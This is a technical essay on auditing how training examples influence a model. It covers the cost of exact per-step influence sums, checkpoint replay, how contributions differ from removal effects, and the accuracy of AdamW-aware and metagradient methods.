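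Query gradients are harder to compute efficiently when there are few queries. The examples in a batch all use the same parameters, but each of the 100 points on the line has different parameters, so a single query has to go through the network alone 100 times. Before each pass, the computer has to write out a complete new set of weights, which may take longer than computing the gradient if the model is large and the query is short. An audit of one query will therefore probably take more than 1.4 times as long as training. With a hundred queries, the computer can process them together at each point, so the time should be closer to what the formula gives.

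The formula also omits the dot products. If the auditor averages the query's gradients over the m points first, each step needs only one dot product per example and query. A dot product takes about two operations per parameter, and a gradient takes about six per parameter and token. With a hundred queries, the dot products add less than 1% to the arithmetic of training on sequences of 4,096 tokens. For the four-token addition problems that Eichin and colleagues used, they would take about eight times as much arithmetic as training. That is more than the query gradients, which at a batch size of 4,000 take 2.5 times as much as training.

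### What has to fit in memory

Eichin and colleagues describe the complete result of an audit as a table with one score for every combination of training step, parameter, training example and output. For their one-layer Transformer, the table for a single query would contain 1,939 × 100,000 × 4,000 × 115, or about 9 × 10¹³, scores. At four bytes each, these would take up 357 terabytes.

An auditor who only wants to know which examples mattered can add up the scores over steps and parameters during the calculation. For one output, this leaves 4,000 numbers, or 16 kilobytes. Keeping a separate score for each step takes 31 megabytes. Even for OPEN-1B, one score per training sequence would take only about 390 megabytes per query. The scores are therefore easy to store, and the difficulty is in the gradients needed to compute them.

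For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, separate gradients for a batch of 256 examples would fill 1.7 terabytes, but they don't all have to be stored at once because backpropagation works through the network layer by layer. *Adaptive Optimization with Examplewise Gradients* (2021) describes how to extract what is needed from each layer's gradients and then discard them. An audit needs the dot product of each example's gradient with the query's gradient for the same layer. The additional memory grows with the batch size and the number of parameters in one layer, but not with the number of layers. If the model had 24 equal layers, the peak would be about 73 gigabytes, and processing the batch in smaller portions would lower it further.

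Momentum complicates an exact audit because each example's contribution to an update includes all of that example's earlier gradients. An auditor who followed the theorem from *ExPLAIND* literally would have to store a vector with one entry per parameter for every example seen so far.

Changing the order of the sums avoids this. Instead of carrying each example's old gradients forward, the auditor can carry the query's sensitivity backward, from the last step to the first:

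Rᵢ = aᵢ × Qᵢ / (√v̂ᵢ + ε) + β₁ × Rᵢ₊₁

where aᵢ = ηᵢ(1 − β₁)/(1 − β₁ⁱ⁺¹), v̂ᵢ is the second moment that AdamW used at step i, and R is zero after the last step. The contribution of example k's gradient at step i, including all its delayed effects, is then

−wᵢₖ × Rᵢ · ∇Lₖ(θᵢ)

This gives the same total for each example as the original theorem, but it needs one running vector per query instead of one per example. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the vectors take 6.8 gigabytes for one query and 680 gigabytes for a hundred. The 680 gigabytes would have to be spread over several processors or kept in slower memory. The auditor also visits the training steps in reverse order.

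### Adding gradients before the dot product

An auditor who does not need a score for every example can save memory without losing accuracy. Eichin and colleagues prove that an auditor can add up the gradients of a group of examples, take one dot product with the query's gradient, and get exactly the sum of the separate contributions. Suppose the query's gradient is (2, −1) and two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 4). The separate dot products are 5 and −6, which sum to −1. The two gradients sum to (2, 5), whose dot product with (2, −1) is also −1.

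If one example in a group scores 5, pushing the output strongly up, and the other scores −6, pushing it strongly down, the group's score is −1. The individual scores can't be recovered from that sum, so an auditor who later wants them has to compute the group's gradients again. A score near zero may mean that the group had no influence or that its members' effects cancelled out.

Grouping also solves the problem with momentum. The auditor keeps one running average of gradients for each group and updates it the way AdamW updates its first moment, so the audit can move forward through the run. OPEN-1B's training data came from four sources: general web pages, educational web pages, code, and scientific and mathematical texts. Four running averages for 1.61 billion parameters take about 26 gigabytes, whereas one for each of the 98 million sequences would take about 630 petabytes. The auditor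 would still need a rule for sequences that join documents from different sources.

Auditing groups of examples saves less time than memory, because every example still has to go through the network. The software can sum the gradients within a group, as in ordinary training, instead of extracting each one, and each group needs only one dot product per query. The auditor can skip computing the training gradients only if all the data form one group and every parameter state is available. In that case, the data's total contribution to an AdamW update is the recorded change in the parameters minus the change due to weight decay.

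How to group the training examples depends on the question. A comparison of data sources needs only a few groups, while a payment scheme needs one for each rights holder. A group can also be a single example. In the EuroLLM study, Eichin and colleagues treated each sequence of 4,096 tokens as one example, although each predicted token could be counted as its own example.

### Storing states or recomputing them

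AdamW keeps two running averages, each as large as the weights, so a checkpoint that can resume training is three times the size of the weights alone. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model in 32-bit precision, each checkpoint takes up 20.4 gigabytes, and saving one at each of 100,000 steps would fill about 2 petabytes.

Replay reduces storage by recomputing most states when the audit needs them. Replaying the run forward adds almost no computation, because the gradients the auditor calculates for the examples also determine the next update. The auditor can start from the initial parameters and discard each state after use. Going through the states in reverse order takes more computation, because training cannot run backward.

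Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They were calculating metagradients, which measure how a trained model's output responds to small changes in the training set-up, such as the weight given to each example. This also requires visiting the states from last to first. Their simplest scheme saves every other state and recomputes the ones in between, which halves the storage but adds half a training run of computation.

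Their main method saves far more memory. It divides the run into k segments and keeps only the state at the start of each. It then replays the last segment, divides it into k shorter segments, and repeats this on the last of those until it has k consecutive states in memory. It uses these states in reverse order, deletes them, and moves to the segment before. For a run of T steps, the number of stored states grows as k × logₖ(T).

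| Method for 100,000 steps | States held at once | Storage | Steps replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 100,000 | 2.04 PB | 0 |
| Save every other state | 50,000 | 1.02 PB | 50,000 |
| Save every 316th state and replay one segment at a time | about 630 | 13 TB | about 100,000 |
| Divide repeatedly into 10 segments | about 50 | 1 TB | about 400,000 |

The figures in the table are calculations for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Engstrom and colleagues give the total as 1 + logₖ(T) training runs, which is six for the last row. Their total matches the table if it counts the original run and the final reverse pass through the states as one run each.

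The third row is probably the best compromise for most audits. It reduces storage by a factor of about 160 and adds one training run. For one query, an audit with batches of 256 and 100 points would then take 2.4 times as much computation as training. For a hundred queries, it would take 41 times as much, and even the four replays in the last row would increase the total by only about 10%. OPEN-1B's published checkpoints, one for every 100 steps, would suit this method. The auditor would replay one interval at a time and need about 1.6 terabytes of temporary space for its states.

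Replay relies on deterministic training, which takes longer. In tests by Xia and colleagues, the deterministic calculations alone increased the time per step by up to 77% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. OPEN-1B's arithmetic, which also works across different types of hardware, added much more time. However, only the replay has to reproduce every bit. The query's gradients never feed back into the parameters, so small rounding differences cannot build up, and the auditor can in principle compute these gradients with faster software.

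The best spacing between checkpoints depends on how many steps the auditor examines. Xia and colleagues calculate that reaching a randomly chosen step from the preceding checkpoint means replaying an average of 5.5 steps, counting that step, when checkpoints are 10 steps apart, and 50.5 when they are 100 apart. Each step of their 7-billion-parameter fine-tuning run took about 3.5 seconds to replay, but restoring a checkpoint took 0.1 seconds, so they preferred close spacing. Their LoRA checkpoints were small and already in the computer's memory. Reading a 20.4-gigabyte state from a disk would take much longer. A full audit covers every step anyway, so wider spacing hardly changes the amount of replay but requires more temporary storage for each segment.

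### Measured times

Eichin and colleagues report the only measured running times for an exact audit with AdamW. Training and retraining their small models took less than 5 hours in total on part of an A100. One full application of their method to these models took about 20 hours on an H200, a newer and faster GPU. They applied it in full 12 times, including for debugging and additional experiments, which took about 240 GPU-hours in total.

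The same paper describes the cost as "often comparable to a single training run", which is hard to reconcile with these figures. A single application ran on better hardware and still took at least four times as long as all the training and retraining together. The retraining seems to have included a test of removal effects that trained the MNIST classifier on at least 1,000 subsets of its data, so training any one of the models once took only a small part of the 5 hours.

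The number of queries probably explains most of the discrepancy. For one query and one output, the remark agrees well with the formula. The Transformer trained on all 4,000 examples at every step, so an audit with 100 points would take only 1.03 times as much computation as training. But explaining one output for each of the 2,000 test problems would add the equivalent of 50 training runs, and explaining all 115 outputs for each would add about 3,850. Eichin and colleagues do not break the 20 hours down by model or say how many queries they include, so nobody can use the total to check the formula. For a developer planning an audit, "comparable to a single training run" is best read as an estimate for a few queries with one output each.

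Their method took 170 seconds to attribute training data for the MNIST classifier, compared with 114 for TRAK, which works with compressed gradients, and 100 for TracIn. They call these times equivalent, although 170 seconds is 49% longer than TRAK's and 70% longer than TracIn's. If the 5 hours included training the 1,000 or more retrained classifiers, training on the full MNIST subset took at most about 21 seconds, so the audit took at least roughly eight times as long as training. This comparison is uncertain because the timings may come from different hardware.

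The MNIST test shows that an exact audit of a very small model can finish within minutes, but it provides little evidence about larger models. The run had only 20 steps, so fixed overhead, such as loading the data and starting the software, could account for much of the time measured for all three methods. An exact audit also takes longer as training gets longer, because it has to process every additional step. TracIn takes longer only if the auditor adds checkpoints, and the version of TRAK in the comparison uses a single trained model, so a longer training run on the same data need not slow it down. At 8.5 seconds per step, the average in this test, an exact audit of the five-pass version of the same MNIST run would take about 14 minutes, while TRAK could still take about two.

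## Does an exact sum show what the model would have been without an example?

It doesn't, even when the reconstruction error is zero. A per-step influence sum divides the changes that happened during training among the examples. Without one of those examples, later steps would also have gone differently, because the remaining examples would have produced their gradients at different parameter values.

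### A two-step example

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is also its output. The model starts at θ = 0 and trains with a learning rate of 0.5 on the loss ½(θ − y)², whose slope is θ − y. The first step uses example A, with y = 2. The slope is −2, so θ rises by 1. The second step uses example B, with y = 0. The slope is now 1, so θ falls by 0.5 and ends at 0.5. In the per-step influence sum, A contributes +1 and B contributes −0.5, which add up exactly to the final output.

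Without A, θ would still have been 0 at B's step. B's gradient is zero there, so the model would have stayed at 0. A's removal effect is therefore 0.5, half its contribution. B lowered the output only because A had raised it first, but the sum assigns the whole decrease to B because B's gradient produced it.

| Trained on | Sum of contributions | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
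| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | −0.5 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The sum is wrong only in the third row. It correctly predicts the effect of removing B, because there are no steps after B for its removal to change.

Removing A changes the output by 0.5 and removing B changes it by −0.5. These effects add up to 0, but training moved the output by 0.5, so no way of dividing that 0.5 between the two examples can match both. A better integration rule or another path between the two parameter states would not fix this mismatch.

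More training can widen the gap between A's contribution and its removal effect. If ten steps on B follow A instead of one, A's contribution is still +1, but its removal effect falls to about 0.001. Each step on B multiplies the difference that A made by 1 − learning rate × curvature, which is 0.5 here. The same factor determines whether a rounding difference grows or shrinks during a replay. Methods that estimate removal effects have to apply this factor at every later step.

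The factor can also be negative. With a learning rate of 1.5, A moves θ from 0 to 3 and B then moves it to −1.5. Without A, the output would have been 0, so A's removal effect is −1.5, even though its contribution is +3. An auditor who treated the contribution as the removal effect would get the sign wrong as well as the size.

### The test against retrained models

Real training runs have many more examples, and ranking them by contribution might still give roughly the right order. Eichin and colleagues tested this with the LDS, scoring each training example by its total contribution over all steps and parameters.

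Eichin and colleagues retrained the cat-versus-dog ResNet-9 on random halves of the data and report an LDS of 0.06 for the exact sum, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. All three rankings were nearly unrelated to the retrained models' actual outputs, and without a margin of error, the difference of 0.01 is little evidence of which method is better.

Eichin and colleagues retrained the MNIST classifier on 1,000 random subsets, varying the share of images they kept from 50% to 99.9%. Their scores usually did about as well as TracIn's. TRAK did better than both except at 99.9%, where their scores did best. They call this the leave-one-out setting, although it leaves out about five of the 5,120 images.

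Contributions may have done best when five images were left out because those retrained runs were most like the original. Leaving out five images keeps the number of steps at 20. With batches of 256 and one pass through the data, training on half the images takes only 10 steps, so the contributions come from a run twice as long as the runs they are used to predict.

The same scores were better at predicting the effect of removing part of the network. Eichin and colleagues ranked the MNIST classifier's parameters by their contributions, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to zero, except in the output layer. With 70% to 99% of the parameters removed, accuracy was comparable to that of an established pruning method that retrains the network repeatedly, and the outputs stayed closer to the original model's. This effect is probably easier to predict, since deleting a parameter from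 a finished network doesn't change any training step.

### One run or the average run

Eichin and colleagues reply that the LDS measures how data affect the average training run, while their scores describe one specific run. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, make this distinction precise. If f is the output of a retrained model and f̂ is the prediction, then

average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average f)² + variance of f

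where the averages are over random starts and batch orders. A better method can reduce the first term on the right. The second is there for every method, because the data don't determine which outcome a particular run will have. If half the runs give 1 and half give 3, the best prediction is 2, and its average squared error is still 1.

Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the initial parameters, the batch order and every other source of randomness, so that retraining without an example has only one possible result. They call this single-model attribution. Perfect predictions of individual runs could be averaged over many seeds to give the average effect, but a method that predicts only the average cannot recover the individual runs.

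Some experimental evidence supports this reply. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained language models of 86 million and 152 million parameters on web text and arithmetic problems. They used metagradients to score blocks of 512 tokens over short stretches of training. In four 100-step stretches with the larger model, the scores predicted the results of retraining from the same checkpoint with an LDS of 0.86 to 0.99. But when they scored the same blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, the correlations between the runs' rankings of the blocks were only −0.01 to 0.09. Scores that are accurate for one run can therefore look worthless when tested on other runs.

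However, randomness probably does not fully explain an LDS of 0.06. With one seed per subset, the noise that Vary and colleagues measured for a typical CIFAR-10 query would reduce a perfect score to 0.48, and correcting 0.06 for that noise gives only about 0.13. This estimate is rough because their network had ten categories instead of two, and because the contributions also depend on the seed, which could lower the LDS further.

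Holding the run fixed also doesn't make every gradient-based score accurate. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets from a ResNet-9's training data and kept everything else the same, metagradients reached an LDS of 0.96, while two approximate methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, reached about 0.25. Their comparison did not include a per-step influence sum. Lee and colleagues tested something closer to one, the dot product of two gradients at a single checkpoint. Within the same run, its LDS was near zero on subsets for which metagradients scored 0.57 to 0.99.

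A direct test would compare a complete per-step influence sum with models retrained from the same random start and, as far as possible, in the same batch order. Eichin and colleagues do not say whether their retrained models kept the same start or batch order.

Even averaging the contributions over many runs would not turn them into removal effects. Suppose that A and B from the two-step example are equally likely to come first. If B comes first, θ is 0 at that step, so B contributes nothing, and A then raises the output to 1. A's contribution is +1 in both orders. Its removal effect is 0.5 when A comes first and 1 when B comes first, or 0.75 on average. The reply explains why a score from one run may fail on another, but the difference between 1 and 0.75 is not due to chance, because both figures are averages over the two orders.

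The learning rate may be another reason for the low values on MNIST. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* tested scores that do account for how a removal affects later steps. On a small convolutional network, the scores' correlation with the true effect of removing an image from one step was 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001 but 0.09 at 0.001. Eichin and colleagues trained their MNIST classifier at an even higher rate, 0.01.

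### Removal changes a distribution of models

Because training has random elements, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* treats the trained model as one draw from a probability distribution, and defines the influence of an example as the difference between the distributions with and without it. Researchers can measure this difference in several ways:

- The mean influence is the change in the average output. The LDS tests how well a method predicts this.
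- The variance influence is the change in how much the output varies from run to run.
- The Wasserstein distance measures how far the outputs of one set of runs would have to move to match the other set.

The choice of measure can determine whether an example seems to matter. Suppose half the runs with an example output 1 and half output 3, while every run without it outputs 2. The mean influence is zero, even though no run with the example outputs 2. The Wasserstein distance is 1, because each output has to move by 1 to match the runs without the example.

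Similarly, in a small regression experiment in the same paper, removing one training point moved the average prediction most, but removing a different point changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing that second point moved the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. In another experiment, on MNIST, the researchers looked for images whose removal would make a network's output more consistent between runs. Retraining confirmed the predicted drop in variance, and these images differed from the ones that most affected the mean.

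A method could predict the shift in the distribution well and still correlate poorly with the outcome of a single leave-one-out retraining, because detecting the effect of one example takes many runs. The paper attributes such failures to noise rather than to a basic flaw in the methods.

A per-step influence sum describes one training run in detail. An auditor cannot tell from it whether a surprising output is typical of training on that data or the result of an unusual batch order. To find out, the auditor would have to repeat the training with other seeds.

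### When removal changes nothing

Removing an example can have almost no effect on the model because other examples affect it in the same way. Suppose the data contain two copies of example A, and training alternates between them for ten steps, again with y = 2 and a learning rate of 0.5. Each step closes half of the remaining distance to 2.

| | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| First copy | 1.33 | 0.06 |
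| Second copy | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Both together | 2.00 | 2.00 |

If one copy is removed, the other takes five steps and still brings the output to 1.94, but if both are removed, the output stays at 0. The contributions of the two copies add up to their joint effect, but the first copy gets twice as much credit only because it came first. The removal effects are the same for both copies but leave out nearly all of their joint effect.

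Redundancy also affects searches for the most influential group of examples. The usual shortcut is to rank examples by individual score and take the top ones. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* points out that this ignores interactions between examples and overcounts near-duplicates. With the contributions above, both copies could rank near the top, although one would have been enough.

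Zheng Dai and David Gifford studied how the effect of removing a training example changes as the amount of data grows. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) describes their work, which appeared in *Nature Communications* in August 2026. They used diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. To avoid retraining for every image, they built each generator as an ensemble of small components, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image, they switched off the components trained on it. The removal is exact because the remaining components were never trained on the image.

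Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on data sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images from seven public collections. They then regenerated a picture repeatedly, leaving out a different piece of training data each time. A piece could be one image, all the works of one artist or all the photographs of one person. They call the distance between the original picture and the most different version the counterfactual radius. It measures the largest effect of removing any single piece.

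The radius shrank as the data sets grew, which the researchers named attribution decay. It followed an inverse power law, n⁻ᵃ, where n is the number of training images and a is a positive constant. If a were 0.5, for example, going from 256 to 160,000 images would make the radius 25 times smaller. *'Attribution decay' complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (Yavuz, 2026) reproduces a picture from a model trained on works by 744 artists, together with the versions that the model would have produced without each artist.

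The result might have come from the unusual ensemble design, since switching off a few components could change a picture less than retraining an ordinary network would. Dai and Gifford therefore repeated the experiment on a small scale with 1,282 separately trained models, and again found decay. They also found it when they removed the same fraction of the data at every dataset size, so each image's smaller share of a larger collection does not fully explain the decay. Their ensembles produced images about as good as those of 24 conventional diffusion models trained on the same data, though the ensembles did poorly when data were scarce.

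The retraining check did not cover the larger data sets, and even the largest is tiny compared with the billions of images used to train commercial generators. It is not known whether language models show the same decline. Individual examples can also still have a large influence despite a general decline, as did some ImageNet pictures that Feldman and Zhang found.

Dai argues that it makes little sense to attribute an output to a piece of data if removing that piece leaves the output unchanged, or to any of the data if this is true of every piece. The example with two copies shows a weakness in this argument, because removing either copy changes almost nothing, but the output depends entirely on having at least one. A removal effect near zero can mean that an example was irrelevant or that something else could replace it.

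Yavuz discusses a case of this kind with Dai. If a developer removed all of David Hockney's works from the training data, including *A Bigger Splash*, the generator might still produce something like that painting, because parodies and other derivative images would remain. Dai calls such scenarios speculative. Gifford thinks the findings are relevant to whether generated images are derivative works in the legal sense. James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted by MIT, expects attribution to fail for the models that matter and thinks courts will need other ways to assess copying.

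An auditor can tell irrelevant examples from redundant ones by removing whole groups of examples. Lee and colleagues continued training their larger model several times, each time leaving out one kind of data that made up an eighth of the blocks. Without the worked arithmetic examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. The metagradient scores of the worked-example blocks had averaged close to zero because many blocks scored as strongly helpful and many as strongly harmful. The worked examples shared the test problems' format, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

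A per-step influence sum cannot show attribution decay in the same way, because the contributions of the data and of weight decay must add up to the whole change in the output, however many examples there are. If 744 artists shared the data's contribution equally, each would receive about 0.13% of it, even if removing any one of them would leave the picture unchanged.

### Choosing the right answer

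Contributions are useful for reconstructing a particular model's history. They can show when a behaviour appeared, which batches strengthened or weakened it, and how much weight decay added to it. They can also be used to divide a fixed payment among all contributors, but as the two copies show, the payments would depend partly on batch order.

To determine whether a deployed model's decision would have been different without certain records, an auditor needs the effect of removing them from that training run, with the same random start and batch order. A developer who plans to delete data and retrain with a new seed needs the average effect across seeds instead. If consistent results matter, the developer also needs to know how the deletion changes the variance across seeds.

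Findings about categories of data are probably a more reliable basis for decisions about future runs than lists of individual examples. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, worked examples and simple arithmetic facts were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most helpful and most harmful 5% of blocks as in the training data. Changing the seed, batch size or optimizer changed the rankings of individual blocks, but these two categories remained overrepresented.

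An auditor could also use contributions to choose a group of suspicious examples and then retrain without them. If the output stays the same, the auditor still has to check for near-duplicates outside the group before concluding that the examples had no effect.

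## How accurately can the effect of removing an example be computed?

To predict the effect of removing an example without retraining, an auditor has to calculate how the small change it makes to the parameters carries through every later step of the run. The calculation can be almost exact when the auditor removes only a few examples, but it becomes less reliable when the learning rate is high, many steps follow the removal, or the auditor removes a large share of the data.

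### Following a removal through the later steps

Satoshi Hara, Atsushi Nitanda and Takanori Maehara derived the basic formula for plain gradient descent in 2019, and *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* takes it as the starting point for an analysis of errors. The formula estimates how the query's loss changes if example k is missing from the update at step s:

change in loss ≈ (η/b) × ∇L_query(θ_final) · (I − ηH_last) × … × (I − ηHₛ₊₁) × ∇Lₖ(θₛ)

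The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The example's gradient, multiplied by η/b, is its share of the update at step s. Training subtracts this share from the parameters, so leaving the example out shifts them by the same amount in the opposite direction.

Multiplying by each bracket updates the displacement for one later step. H is the Hessian of that step's batch loss, a table of second derivatives that gives how each slope changes when any parameter moves. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. With only one parameter, the bracket would be 1 − learning rate × curvature, the factor by which a difference between two runs grows or shrinks at each step. At the end of the run, the dot product with the query's gradient converts the displacement into a change in loss.

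In the two-step example from the previous section, the single bracket equals 0.5, and the formula gives the exact removal effect because the losses are quadratic. With many parameters, the brackets scale a displacement by different amounts in different directions. If the learning rate is 0.1, a displacement in a direction with curvature 5 halves at every step and is negligible after 20 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.01, 90% of it remains after 100 steps. An example therefore has a lasting effect mainly through directions in which the loss is nearly flat.

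H is too large to write out for a realistic model. For GPT-2 small it would have about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries and fill 62 petabytes. But the formula uses only the product of H with a list of numbers, which software can calculate with about as much work as a few gradients. The auditor can either carry one example's displacement forward to get its effect on every query, or carry one query's gradient backward to get the effect of every example on that query. Most audits involve far fewer queries than examples, so the backward direction usually takes less work.

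The formula estimates the effect of removing an example from a single step. If the example was used in 24 steps, the auditor adds up the 24 estimates. The sum leaves out any interaction between the removals. For instance, removing the example from the first of those steps could make its gradient larger at the second.

### Segments instead of steps

The backward calculation needs the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an approximation called SOURCE that needs only a handful of checkpoints. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average Hessian and the average gradient of each example stay constant within a segment. The brackets for a segment of K steps are then all the same, and their product is approximately exp(−ηKH).

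In a direction with curvature σ, this has two consequences:

- A displacement from an earlier segment shrinks by the factor exp(−ηKσ).
- An example's repeated small effects within the segment build up to its average gradient times (1 − exp(−ηKσ))/σ, divided by the number of training examples.

Suppose a segment has 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, so ηK = 10. If the curvature is 1, the segment removes almost all of an earlier displacement, and the build-up factor is 1. If the curvature is 0.01, about 90% of the earlier displacement remains and the build-up factor is 9.5, close to the maximum of 10 it would reach if displacements didn't decay at all.

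SOURCE estimates the average effect of removing an example over many possible batch orders, without using the step at which the example took part. This suits a developer who plans to retrain, but not an auditor who has to explain one particular run. SOURCE can handle training in stages, such as on one dataset and then another, because an effect from the first stage is multiplied by the factor for the second.

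Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not finished learning or had gone through several stages. Its weak points are the assumption of constant averages, which more segments would improve, and a simplified Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that the simplified Hessian can greatly reduce accuracy. Refining the calculation with a few hundred extra iterations raised the LDS of a closely related method from 0.25 to 0.6 for a convolutional network, averaged over several trained models.

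### Three sources of error

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* divides the error in removal estimates into three kinds. Config-level error arises when the formula assumes a different training procedure from the one used, such as another optimizer or learning-rate schedule. Algorithm-level error comes from approximations in the formula. System-level error, which the paper found to be small, comes from rounding and GPU non-determinism, which also affect retraining.

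An auditor with a good log can get the batches and learning rates right. The optimizer is harder to account for, because Hara's formula assumes plain gradient descent and most developers of large models use AdamW. AdamW spreads an example's effect over many steps, and the example also changes √v̂, the divisor in AdamW's updates.

An auditor who treats AdamW as plain gradient descent can greatly overestimate the effect of removing an example. Suppose one parameter's batch gradient has been 1 for so long that AdamW's running averages of the gradient and its square both equal 1, and every update has the length of the learning rate. At one step, an example supplies 0.1 of the gradient. Under plain gradient descent, removing it would shift the parameter by 0.1 times the learning rate. Under AdamW with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, removing it lowers both averages. The updates are slightly shorter for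 about 14 steps and then slightly longer, because the average of the squared gradient recovers more slowly. If the later batch gradients stay the same, the total shift is only about 0.005 times the learning rate, a twentieth of the prediction for plain gradient descent.

The paper's own method, AdamW-influence, follows three displacements at once: δθ in the parameters, δm in the first moment and δv in the second. At the step of the removal, the batch gradient loses the example's share, which changes both averages. At each later step,

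new δm = β₁ × δm + (1 − β₁) × Hδθ

new δv = β₂ × δv + 2(1 − β₂) × g × Hδθ

new δθ = (1 − ηλ) × δθ − η × [δm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − m̂ × δv̂ / (2√v̂(√v̂ + ε)²)]

where δm̂ and δv̂ are the new displacements after AdamW's correction for starting at zero. The first term in the square brackets is the effect of the changed momentum, and the second is the effect of the changed divisor. If the auditor turns off both averages and weight decay, the three lines reduce to Hara's formula.

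To test the method, the researchers retrained models with one example missing from one training step and everything else unchanged. They did this for 200 examples for MNIST and 50 for each language model, then compared the true effects with the estimates. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates they list.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | Formula for plain gradient descent |
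|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Accounting for AdamW raised the correlation in every row and roughly doubled it in most of the language-model rows. The largest relative gain was sixfold, for the convolutional network at a learning rate of 0.001, but even the improved correlation there is too low to be useful.

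The best MNIST results come from networks that had hardly learned anything. Each run made one pass through about 5,000 digits in 78 steps. AdamW moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.00001 no parameter could move much more than 0.0008. The Llama run had only 64 steps, and its learning rate was scheduled to rise gradually over 100, so training apparently ended before the rate reached the value in the table. In a separate experiment on choosing training data, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca at 0.000002, a rate at which the correlation was 0.342. GPT-2 is the most encouraging case because its correlation stayed above 0.7 at all three learning rates.

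AdamW-influence takes about three times as much memory and computation as the equivalent method for plain gradient descent. It summarises the later steps in one matrix that can be reused for any number of queries. For p parameters, the matrix has 3p² entries. The fully connected network has about 13,000 parameters, so its matrix takes 2 gigabytes, but the matrix for GPT-2 small would take about 185 petabytes. For the language models, the researchers therefore tracked only a small random selection of parameters, listed as 512 for GPT-2 and 256 for Llama, and averaged the scores over ten selections.

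### Why the error grows

Once the formula matched the optimizer, nearly all the remaining error in the fully connected network came from estimating how far the final parameters would move. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* traces this error to the learning rate and the number of steps after the removal.

The learning rate affects the formula's accuracy because the formula uses the curvature at the recorded parameters, while the retrained model passes through different ones. In the two-step example, A moved θ from 0 to 1 with a learning rate of 0.5. Suppose B's loss is now θ⁴/4, which has slope θ³ and curvature 3θ². B then moves θ from 1 to 0.5. Without A, θ would have stayed at 0, so removing A lowers the output by 0.5. The formula multiplies the change in θ from removing A's step, −1, by 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, and predicts that the output will rise by 0.5. With a learning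 rate of 0.05, A moves θ only to 0.1. Removing A then lowers the output by 0.09995, and the formula predicts a drop of 0.09985.

Each later step adds a new error of this kind and carries the earlier ones forward, so accuracy depends on how many steps follow. Near the end of the MNIST runs, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates. It was less accurate for earlier batches.

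The two causes also matter when researchers use such scores to choose training data. They can score each candidate example by its expected effect K steps later. A larger K captures more of the example's consequences but adds more error. Of the four values of K tested on the fully connected network, the best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

The paper also offers an estimate of the error that requires no retraining. At each step, the new error in a parameter is roughly in proportion to

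η × (|δθ|² / √v̂ + (Hδθ)² / v̂)

where |δθ| is the length of the whole displacement and Hδθ stands for the entry belonging to that parameter. The auditor carries these errors through the remaining steps and adds them up, which takes one extra Hessian product per step. In four tests on MNIST, with 4,992 training examples each, the estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the final parameters. An auditor could use it to decide which removal effects to confirm by retraining. It does not give the sign of the error or its size in the query's output, and nobody has tested it on a language model.

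Some of the remaining error may come from two approximations AdamW-influence makes besides treating the effect as linear. It replaces each Hessian with an average of products of gradients, and for most of the models it tracks only some of the parameters. A method without these two approximations could be more accurate on the same run.

### Metagradients

A metagradient avoids both shortcuts. The auditor gives every training example a weight of 1, treats the whole training run as one long calculation, and asks how fast the final output would change if each weight changed slightly. Removing an example means lowering its weight from 1 to 0, so the prediction for a group is

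output without the group ≈ output − sum of the metagradients of its members

The calculation runs backward through training, as with Hara's formula. At each step, software differentiates the actual update rule, including AdamW's two averages. This gives the effect of the weight on each example in that batch and the sensitivity to the previous state, which the software passes to the preceding training step.

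The mathematics is old, but it required too much memory to be practical. Engstrom and colleagues note that differentiating even a small MNIST run in the ordinary way would require storing terabytes of intermediate results. Their algorithm, REPLAY, avoids this with the small tree of checkpoints described earlier, and they report that it works for models with billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

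An experiment on CIFAR-10 gives indirect evidence that metagradients point in the right direction. Using them to alter a small fraction of the training images, with the aim of lowering test accuracy as much as possible, reduced it from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%.

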